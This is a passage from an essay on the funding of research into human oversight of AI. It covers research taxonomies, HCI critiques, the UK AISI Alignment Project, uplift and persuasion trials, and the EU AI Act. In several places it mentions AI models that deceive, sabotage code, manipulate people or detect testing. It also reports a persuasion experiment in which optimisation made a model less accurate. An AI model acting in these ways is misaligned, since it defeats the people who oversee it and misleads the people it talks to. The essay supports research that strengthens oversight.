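| Robustness to unfamiliar situations | 1/10 | 3/10 |

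At least one prominent researcher who worried about extinction thought that studying people with machines was valuable. Critch scored human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together, far higher than preference learning, which includes training on human feedback. He also wrote that AI would be better for the world if most AI researchers moved into human-robot interaction.

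Critch's reason was indirect, however. He thought the move would make AI researchers think more often about real people and their vulnerabilities, and did not argue that experiments would help overseers catch a dangerous system. The ranking also has no row for HCI or human oversight. Critch developed these views while writing *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a longer report that openly neglects many safety and social problems that do not threaten human existence. Someone who learned the field from such work could easily conclude that over-reliance on a hiring chatbot belonged to another field.

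### Maps without a place for the overseer

Donors can use published maps of safety research to see what others neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, with 31 papers, is "enhancing human feedback". Its main examples are methods such as debate and replacing human ratings with AI ones, rather than the research on people that the name suggests.

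Delaney and colleagues wanted to show funders which work companies would probably leave undone. They named three areas, none of them about human supervisors. But they took their categories largely from earlier research agendas, including one by Open Philanthropy. If those agendas left out research on human supervisors, a donor could not discover the gap by counting papers in each category.

Other overviews of the field mention this research but treat it as peripheral. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, lists scalable oversight second among 31 topics. "User interface design", which includes designing for effective oversight, is 29th, in a closing group that the author describes as relevant to safety but "less associated" with it. The taxonomy therefore treats debate between two AIs as a core topic,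 but not the design of the screen on which a person reads their arguments.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), which Coefficient Giving funded, has no heading for human supervision. The closest headings are "data quality for alignment", with five pieces of work, and debate, with six. Sparse coding, a way of finding concepts inside neural networks, has 44. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and relied heavily on alignment papers and forum posts, so they may have missed relevant work in human-computer interaction journals. *The AI risk repository* (2024) treats human-computer interaction as a separate domain of harm from "AI system safety, failures & limitations". Accidents often involve both, because an AI makes a mistake and a person accepts it.

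Reviewers can also exclude human factors research before they sort papers by topic. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched for AI papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". A paper on automation bias might contain no such words. They also dropped papers whose lessons applied to only one field, which would rule out many studies of pilots, radiologists and airport screeners. They sorted the remaining 383 papers, all from before November 2023, into eight kinds of risk. The second most common was "lack of monitoring", but its two example papers are about interpreting neural networks, not about the people who monitor them.

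Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a broader definition of AI safety, because defining it as the prevention of extinction puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They think researchers should treat the field as part of the longer tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. This is a good argument, and a donor who accepted it would have had less reason to dismiss the hiring trial. But in their results, people appear mostly in the reasons given for the research, in words such as "trust" and "accountability", while most of the methods are algorithms. Even a much broader definition would not have brought in the study of overseers unless reviewers had also changed what they searched for.

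### Advice to social scientists

In 2019, Irving and Askell called for social scientists to join AI safety research. The forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* argues that readers took this call too broadly. Its writer, who has a doctorate in computational cognitive science, thought the article described a few jobs, perhaps zero to two a year, for top researchers who could program and had run large experiments. OpenAI and Ought had hired for such work, and Google DeepMind was hiring for one position. An applicant told the writer that DeepMind's early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research with people. The writer advises most social scientists to go into technical research, AI policy, operations or recruiting others.

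This was probably sound career advice, but it takes the number of jobs as given, and donors partly determine that number. If donors fund few experiments with people, there will be few jobs, and a sensible adviser will send social scientists elsewhere, leaving few of them able to propose such experiments.

The writer also found the jobs unappealing, because they had studied psychology to learn about people. Experiments that copied AI training methods with people in place of the machine were "not really about understanding how humans work". Someone who wanted to know why reviewers miss errors might have felt the same about Ought.

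### What HCI researchers objected to

HCI researchers had meanwhile produced advice that suits overseers. In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a set of 18 rules for designers. They had 49 practitioners test the rules against 20 popular products. The rules include telling people how well a system can do its job and making it easy to correct, and an engineer who approves an agent's commands needs both. But these were everyday products such as music recommenders, so an alignment researcher had little reason to read the guidelines as safety research.

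Some HCI researchers thought alignment researchers were repeating their work. *HCC Is All You Need* (2024) argues that alignment is just human-centred computing, a field that had spent 40 years asking whom technology serves and how designers can find out what those people want. It urges alignment researchers to use the field's findings instead of "re-inventing them under new names". The complaint has some merit, since Ought did rediscover several lessons of crowd work. But knowing what users want does not tell researchers how to handle a model that hides its intentions.

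Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people interpret data, made a more careful criticism in a 2024 blog post. She compared HCI researchers to a statistician who is hired to choose the right technique but helps most by telling the client they collected the wrong data. HCI researchers can help with narrow tasks, such as designing the screen on which raters compare answers, but Hullman thought experts in perception and decision-making would often be more useful for that, and that machine learning researchers could probably manage alone. She thought HCI researchers could contribute more by asking who will use a system and what they need from it, which might mean rethinking the system from the start.

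Hullman saw little reason for machine learning researchers to want such collaboration, because it is slow and their own field moves fast. She thought HCI researchers who wanted influence should learn machine learning and publish at its conferences. That is realistic, but it leaves all the adapting to HCI researchers, whose field had less money and fewer jobs to offer in AI safety.

A reader replied that alignment researchers would see the user interface as one of many places where an advanced AI could fail, and not the most worrying one. The reader could not see how a better interface would help if a system developed a goal that conflicted with human goals and was clever enough to manipulate people to achieve it. Hullman answered that HCI covers far more than the interface. The AI in the reader's example succeeds only if it can manipulate someone, so measuring how easily people give in, and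 under what conditions, is useful even if no interface can protect them.

Cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is limited even when they publish at the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from 12 machine learning and language processing conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. A handful of researchers provided most of the links between the two groups. The 83% figure alone is weak evidence of a divide because it depends on the groups' relative sizes. If researchers mixed freely, about half of collaborations would stay inside a group when the groups were equal in size, but about 82% would if one group made up 90% of researchers. The study also found that researchers in the two groups were harder to connect through chains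 of co-authors, which is better evidence of a divide. It did not include HCI conferences, so it does not measure how far HCI researchers were from either group.

### Who else was paying, and what it cost

A donor might have known that this research mattered and still expected others to fund it. Public science agencies did pay for some of it. The US National Science Foundation supported the New York University debate experiments, and the German research ministry supported part of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interfaces for people who oversee AI. The studies' acknowledgements do not show how much public money went to the topic.

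Companies fund safety research to improve their reputation, comply with regulation and make their products more useful, according to Delaney and colleagues. A trial of explanations in a hiring tool could serve all three purposes. But a company has less reason to publish evidence that customers cannot supervise its product. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests, which companies may be tempted to make too easy, and recommend that governments and philanthropists fund such tests regardless of how much companies spend. Anthropic did publish its testers' poor results, but those results supported its switch to the automated check.

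Cost explains less of the low funding than it might seem to. Suppose half of managers accept a wrong score without explanations, and a researcher wants a 95% chance of detecting a fall to 40% with them. She needs about 640 people in each of two groups. If each person spends a few minutes on one candidate for $10, paying them costs about $13,000. If each is a specialist who charges $200, it costs about $256,000. The first amount is below the $50,000 minimum in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, and the second is well within its range. Ought's grants also show that donors would pay for people's time when they valued the work.

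A better reason for hesitation is that a large study takes months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear from week to week, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. They suggest using earlier human trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a danger threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues add that companies often update models without notice, which makes studies hard to repeat. They also mention unrepresentative participants and the ethics of exposing people to harmful output. These are real obstacles, but researchers in medicine and psychology deal with similar ones.

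Cheap AI judges gave researchers another reason to avoid human participants, but only in recent years, so they don't explain why donors funded so little human factors research in Ought's day.

The habit of leaving people out also extends well beyond AI risk donors. Explainable AI aims to help people understand what an AI did. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search for explainable AI papers that mentioned testing with people. Of the 237 relevant papers it found, 54% contained such a test. The papers with tests make up about 0.7% of all explainable AI papers, which implies a total of around 18,000. The search may have missed papers that tested people without mentioning it in their titles or abstracts, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. AI risk donors recruited mostly from this research culture, though they did not create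 it.

HCI researchers may also have received few grants because few of them applied. Hullman's account of their incentives and the forum post's advice both make this plausible, but neither includes the number of applications. This explanation is hard to separate from how the work was classified, since the wording of the calls probably discouraged some researchers from applying.

### The case that donors were right

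A donor with limited money should usually avoid paying for what others will fund anyway. HCI was already a large academic field, and alignment researchers could use its results for free. Shi and colleagues, for example, trace the idea of complementarity to HCI and decision research. On this view, AI risk donors were right to leave the hiring trial to companies and science agencies and to pay for work on deceptive models, which few others would fund.

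Funding research on human oversight could even do harm. Critch gave preference learning a low score partly because companies would use it to sell products and because progress in getting AI to do what people want lets companies release powerful systems sooner. Similarly, if a better approval screen made customers comfortable with agents that run unsupervised for hours, companies would sell more of them, perhaps before anyone knew whether the screen worked against a deceptive agent.

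Donors might also have expected human oversight to become unnecessary once AI was reliably aligned. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and companies' own safety rules require human oversight now. Their reply is strong against a company that wants to drop oversight today, but weaker against a donor planning for systems several years away, for whom current legal requirements matter less than whether people will be able to contribute anything by then.

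The argument from other funders is the strongest of these, and it depends on what those funders paid for. Vaccaro and colleagues note that HCI researchers had applied their methods almost entirely to benign tasks, such as writing and medical decisions. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no research on how to scale human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that AI research agents produce. They had some reason to emphasise the gap because they were proposing their own method, but they had also reviewed the work on scalable oversight.

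So a donor could reasonably have refused to fund the hiring trial, which had other likely backers. By the same reasoning, a donor would have had reason to fund a trial of engineers reviewing hundreds of changes a day from agents that might be sabotaging the code. Science agencies had rarely paid for anything like it, and a company that sells such agents might not want to publish the result.

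## Human-participant research in government institutes and new funds since 2023

In November 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test advanced AI. The United States, Canada and Singapore followed with their own institutes, and AI companies and philanthropists opened new funds. These institutes and funds have supported much larger studies with human participants than AI risk donors had paid for before, but most of the participants were not supervising AI systems.

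Researchers have run three kinds of study with human participants. Uplift studies measure whether AI helps people do something harmful, so researchers might let novices use a chatbot for dangerous laboratory work. Influence studies measure whether AI changes what people believe or feel, so the chatbot might argue with voters about taxes. Oversight studies measure whether people can catch and correct an AI's mistakes, so engineers might look for faults in the chatbot's code. The same chatbot could be tested in all three ways, but only oversight studies give participants the job of overruling it.

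### Does AI help people do harm?

The largest public trial of AI uplift in a biology laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and paid them for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety rules but not how to do the tasks. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the ordinary internet.

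Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

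The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the central tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The AI models it used are also well over a year old. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

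The trial also contains an unplanned test of oversight. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. The researchers recorded the participants' conversations with the models, so someone could count how often people followed or caught wrong suggestions without running another trial.

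The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, helped pay for the trial. Each had one representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design.

### Does AI change what people believe?

AISI and researchers from Oxford, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the London School of Economics ran the largest study of AI persuasion so far. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with an AI model instructed to persuade them of a given position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no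 such conversation. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 issues.

Models told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy tested. Talking to GPT-4o persuaded people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

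Bigger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. To train for persuasion directly, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a much larger commercial model. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

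The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This resembles the experiment in which training on human approval made a model's mistakes harder to spot, except that here the researchers rewarded changes of opinion. UK AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that false claims may not be more persuasive than true ones. A model that makes more claims may simply run out of accurate facts.

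For supervisors, the number of claims may matter more than the change in opinion. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, told to rely on facts, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations averaged nine minutes, which left about 20 seconds to check each claim. But the study did not ask participants to check anything, and a change in political opinion is not a mistake, so the results cannot show how many of the false claims people noticed. Asking participants afterwards which claims they doubted would have made it an oversight study as well.

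The results may also overstate how much persuasion happens outside experiments. UK AISI notes that the most effective persuasion came in long conversations full of information, and that people may not choose to have such conversations about politics when no researcher is paying them.

### What the Alignment Project asks about supervisors

AISI took up the oversight question mainly through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. One was cognitive science, where its aim, stated in *Cognitive Science*, was to "map and mitigate the biases and limitations of human supervision". Much of the agenda follows from the 2019 call for social scientists, which was co-written by Geoffrey Irving, who had become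 AISI's chief scientist by the time the fund launched.

The first part of the agenda concerns systematic human error. AISI wants to know how raters who know less than a model, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems, can train it to produce good work and not just work they like. Its questions include whether raters should discuss an answer before judging it, whether they can learn which answers deserve more of their time, and whether people ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically.

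AISI also asks whether developers should give more weight to more confident raters. Suppose two raters call a script safe with 75% confidence each, and a third calls it dangerous with 99% confidence. If they judge independently and their confidence is accurate, the odds that the script is dangerous are 99 ÷ (3 × 3), or 11 to 1, so the third rater should overrule the others. But exam answers that reached 99% confidence in Bowman's group vote were right only 81% of the time. If the third rater is that overconfident, the odds that she is right are about 4.3 to 1, the combined odds of danger fall to 0.47 to 1, and the script is probably safe. Weighting by confidence helps only if developers first measure how accurate each rater's confidence is.

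The second part of the agenda is to test oversight methods on people, including methods that today's models cannot yet carry out. AISI gives the example of cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020 to stop debaters from winning with ambiguous language. In a debate between two AIs, the developer can save copies of each debater during the debate. If a debater later claims to have meant something else, its opponent can question the earlier copy, which does not know how the argument has developed. Later experiments with human debaters left this out. Experimenters cannot restore a person to an earlier state of mind, so they would need a substitute for the saved copy.

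AISI also wants people to try a newer method, prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other judges how likely each is to be true. In theory, the method avoids long arguments that nobody can refute, provided certain conditions hold, but AISI knew of no test of it. One condition is stability, which means that small changes in people's judgments must not change the result much. If a claim depends on 20 independent steps and a judge gives each a 99% chance of being right, the claim has an 82% chance. At 97% per step, it has a 54% chance. Few people can tell 97% from 99%, so an experiment might well find that the method is unstable with human judges.

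The third part calls for trials of how people should audit suspicious activity by AI agents, including how auditors can stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine.

AISI offered human factors researchers a better opportunity than Open Philanthropy's 2025 call did, because AISI set scientific as well as engineering goals and described the mental and social processes behind good supervision as interesting in their own right. A psychologist could propose to study why reviewers miss errors without also training a model.

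### Sixty grants and no second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants, which averaged about £450,000. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans before reviewers made the final selection. By then, new backers including OpenAI and Microsoft had raised the total funding to £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research AI alignment*.

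The announcement named cognitive science among the winners' fields, but it did not count projects by field or state what each received. The three projects it described in detail are a safer design for AI systems, an application of economic theory to rules for AI, and an effort to make training more predictable. Researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen won funding to study whether models can tell that they are being tested. None of these four projects tests human supervisors, but four of 60 are too few to show how much funding went to research on people. Three grants of average size for such research would total about $1.8 million, more than the roughly $1.2 million in smaller grants for debate, sandwiching and related work listed earlier.

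The programme was large for this field. Its original £15 million, about $20 million, was more than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That category is much narrower than Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety and security as a whole. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder, which gave Transformer access to informed people but also an interest in the comparison.

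The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second funding round in summer 2026, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said instead that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. This probably hurt HCI and human factors researchers more than machine learning researchers, who had other funders. Researchers who first heard of AI alignment through the first round would have needed a second round to submit better proposals.

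### Other institutes and funds

AISI's other grants are smaller and cover broader subjects. Its Challenge Fund, described in UK AISI's *Grants*, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, mostly for research on misuse, cyber-attacks and protecting important services. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000, chosen from over 300 applications, to protect systems in which companies and governments install AI, such as hospitals and financial markets. A study of how nurses supervise a diagnostic tool could have fitted that programme, but the programme focused on whole systems rather than the people overseeing the AI.

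The US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has mostly published tests of models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), went further towards studying users with its ARIA programme, launched in May 2024. ARIA tests an AI application in three stages. Testers first examine the model and then try to make it misbehave. In the third stage, ordinary people use it for everyday tasks such as planning meals. This last stage can reveal problems that appear only in use, but it mainly measures how the application behaves, not how many of its mistakes users catch.

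Canada's institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, help fund the Alignment Project. Singapore has organised exercises in which people from several Asian countries tried to draw out models' cultural biases. It also funds research on overseers. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge funding from Singapore's National Research Foundation and its media regulator, as well as the European Commission, the Dutch and German research councils and the British Academy. The British Academy's fellowship was for a project on "The Emerging Laws of Oversight". The European Union's regional development fund and the German state of Saarland helped pay for *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*.

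The projects these agencies funded concern courts, public services and trustworthy AI in general. None of their titles mentions AI agents that might work against their overseers.

Industry money has gone to other kinds of research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, testing AI agents and synthetic content. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building AI monitors that look for scheming by other AI systems, but the fund issued no call for research on people who oversee AI systems.

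Philanthropic calls for proposals have moved somewhat towards research with human participants, though neither of the two Open Philanthropy calls described here was about supervising AI. In November 2023 it asked for research on the real-world effects of systems built on language models, for which randomised trials and surveys were suitable methods. Its later call on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning covered tools that might help people think better. These would be useful to overseers if the tools work under pressure.

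Small donors still support some oversight studies directly. *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm* describes Rishub's project on combining human and AI judgments, which cost $18,000 in autumn 2025. SPAR, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, provided $16,000, and he paid the rest himself. He spent about 90% of the $18,000 on online participants. He budgeted $30,000 for the next stage, half of it for experiments with people. The whole project would cost $48,000, less than the $50,000 minimum in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

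### What European law requires

European law may create more demand for this research than any fund does. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their own possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

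That wording is unusually close to the research, but awareness is a weak safeguard. Dissanayake's participants missed most of the hidden defects in an agent's code even though they had been warned that it could contain them. A company might reasonably think it had complied by training its staff and putting a warning on the screen. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch and does not explicitly require anyone to measure that share.

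For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires, in most cases, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, they will both accept 9%. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, the figure could be close to 30%. Researchers could find out which figure is closer to the truth by showing false matches to pairs of officers, and police forces could then decide whether a second officer is worth the cost.

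These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Mitchell and colleagues are right that some rules already require human oversight, but the EU's most detailed rule on it does not yet apply. Because of the delay, researchers have more time to find out what works, though companies have less reason to fund that research soon.

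### Has oversight research kept up?

Research on all three questions has grown. Before the 2025 trial, hands-on laboratory studies of uplift typically had ten participants or fewer. Bowman's first sandwiching experiment in 2022 also had ten, while Anthropic's 2026 test of approval prompts had 1,053. The number of participants is a misleading measure of the effort behind a study, however, because each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command. Total participant time is a better measure.

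| Question | Study | Participants | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Hong and colleagues | 153 | 22,600 hours in the laboratory |
| Influence | Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 13,700 hours of conversation |
| Oversight | Recchia's group, second experiment | 106 | 1,700 hours of research |

The times are estimates from the average length of a session, conversation or question. The uplift trial needed far more hours than a study of people checking text because laboratory work is slow, and Recchia's group learned a lot from 1,700 hours, but the gap in hours is still large. An oversight trial as large as the persuasion study could test several kinds of AI help on several kinds of reviewer, with enough people in each group to detect modest differences.

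Oversight research has probably not grown as fast as research on uplift and influence, which each have a clear sponsor with a decision to make. AI companies and governments treat biological misuse as one of the most serious risks of new models, so the results of an uplift trial can affect whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards. Governments worry about AI in elections, and UK AISI has also published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and whether people want AI to behave more like a person. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed vacancies in a Human Influence team and a Chem/Bio team, but no team named for human oversight, which falls under alignment.

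Companies also have to decide whether to count a human reviewer as a safeguard when they release an agent. Anthropic ran its test of approval prompts to inform such a decision, but no government institute has yet published a trial of that kind.
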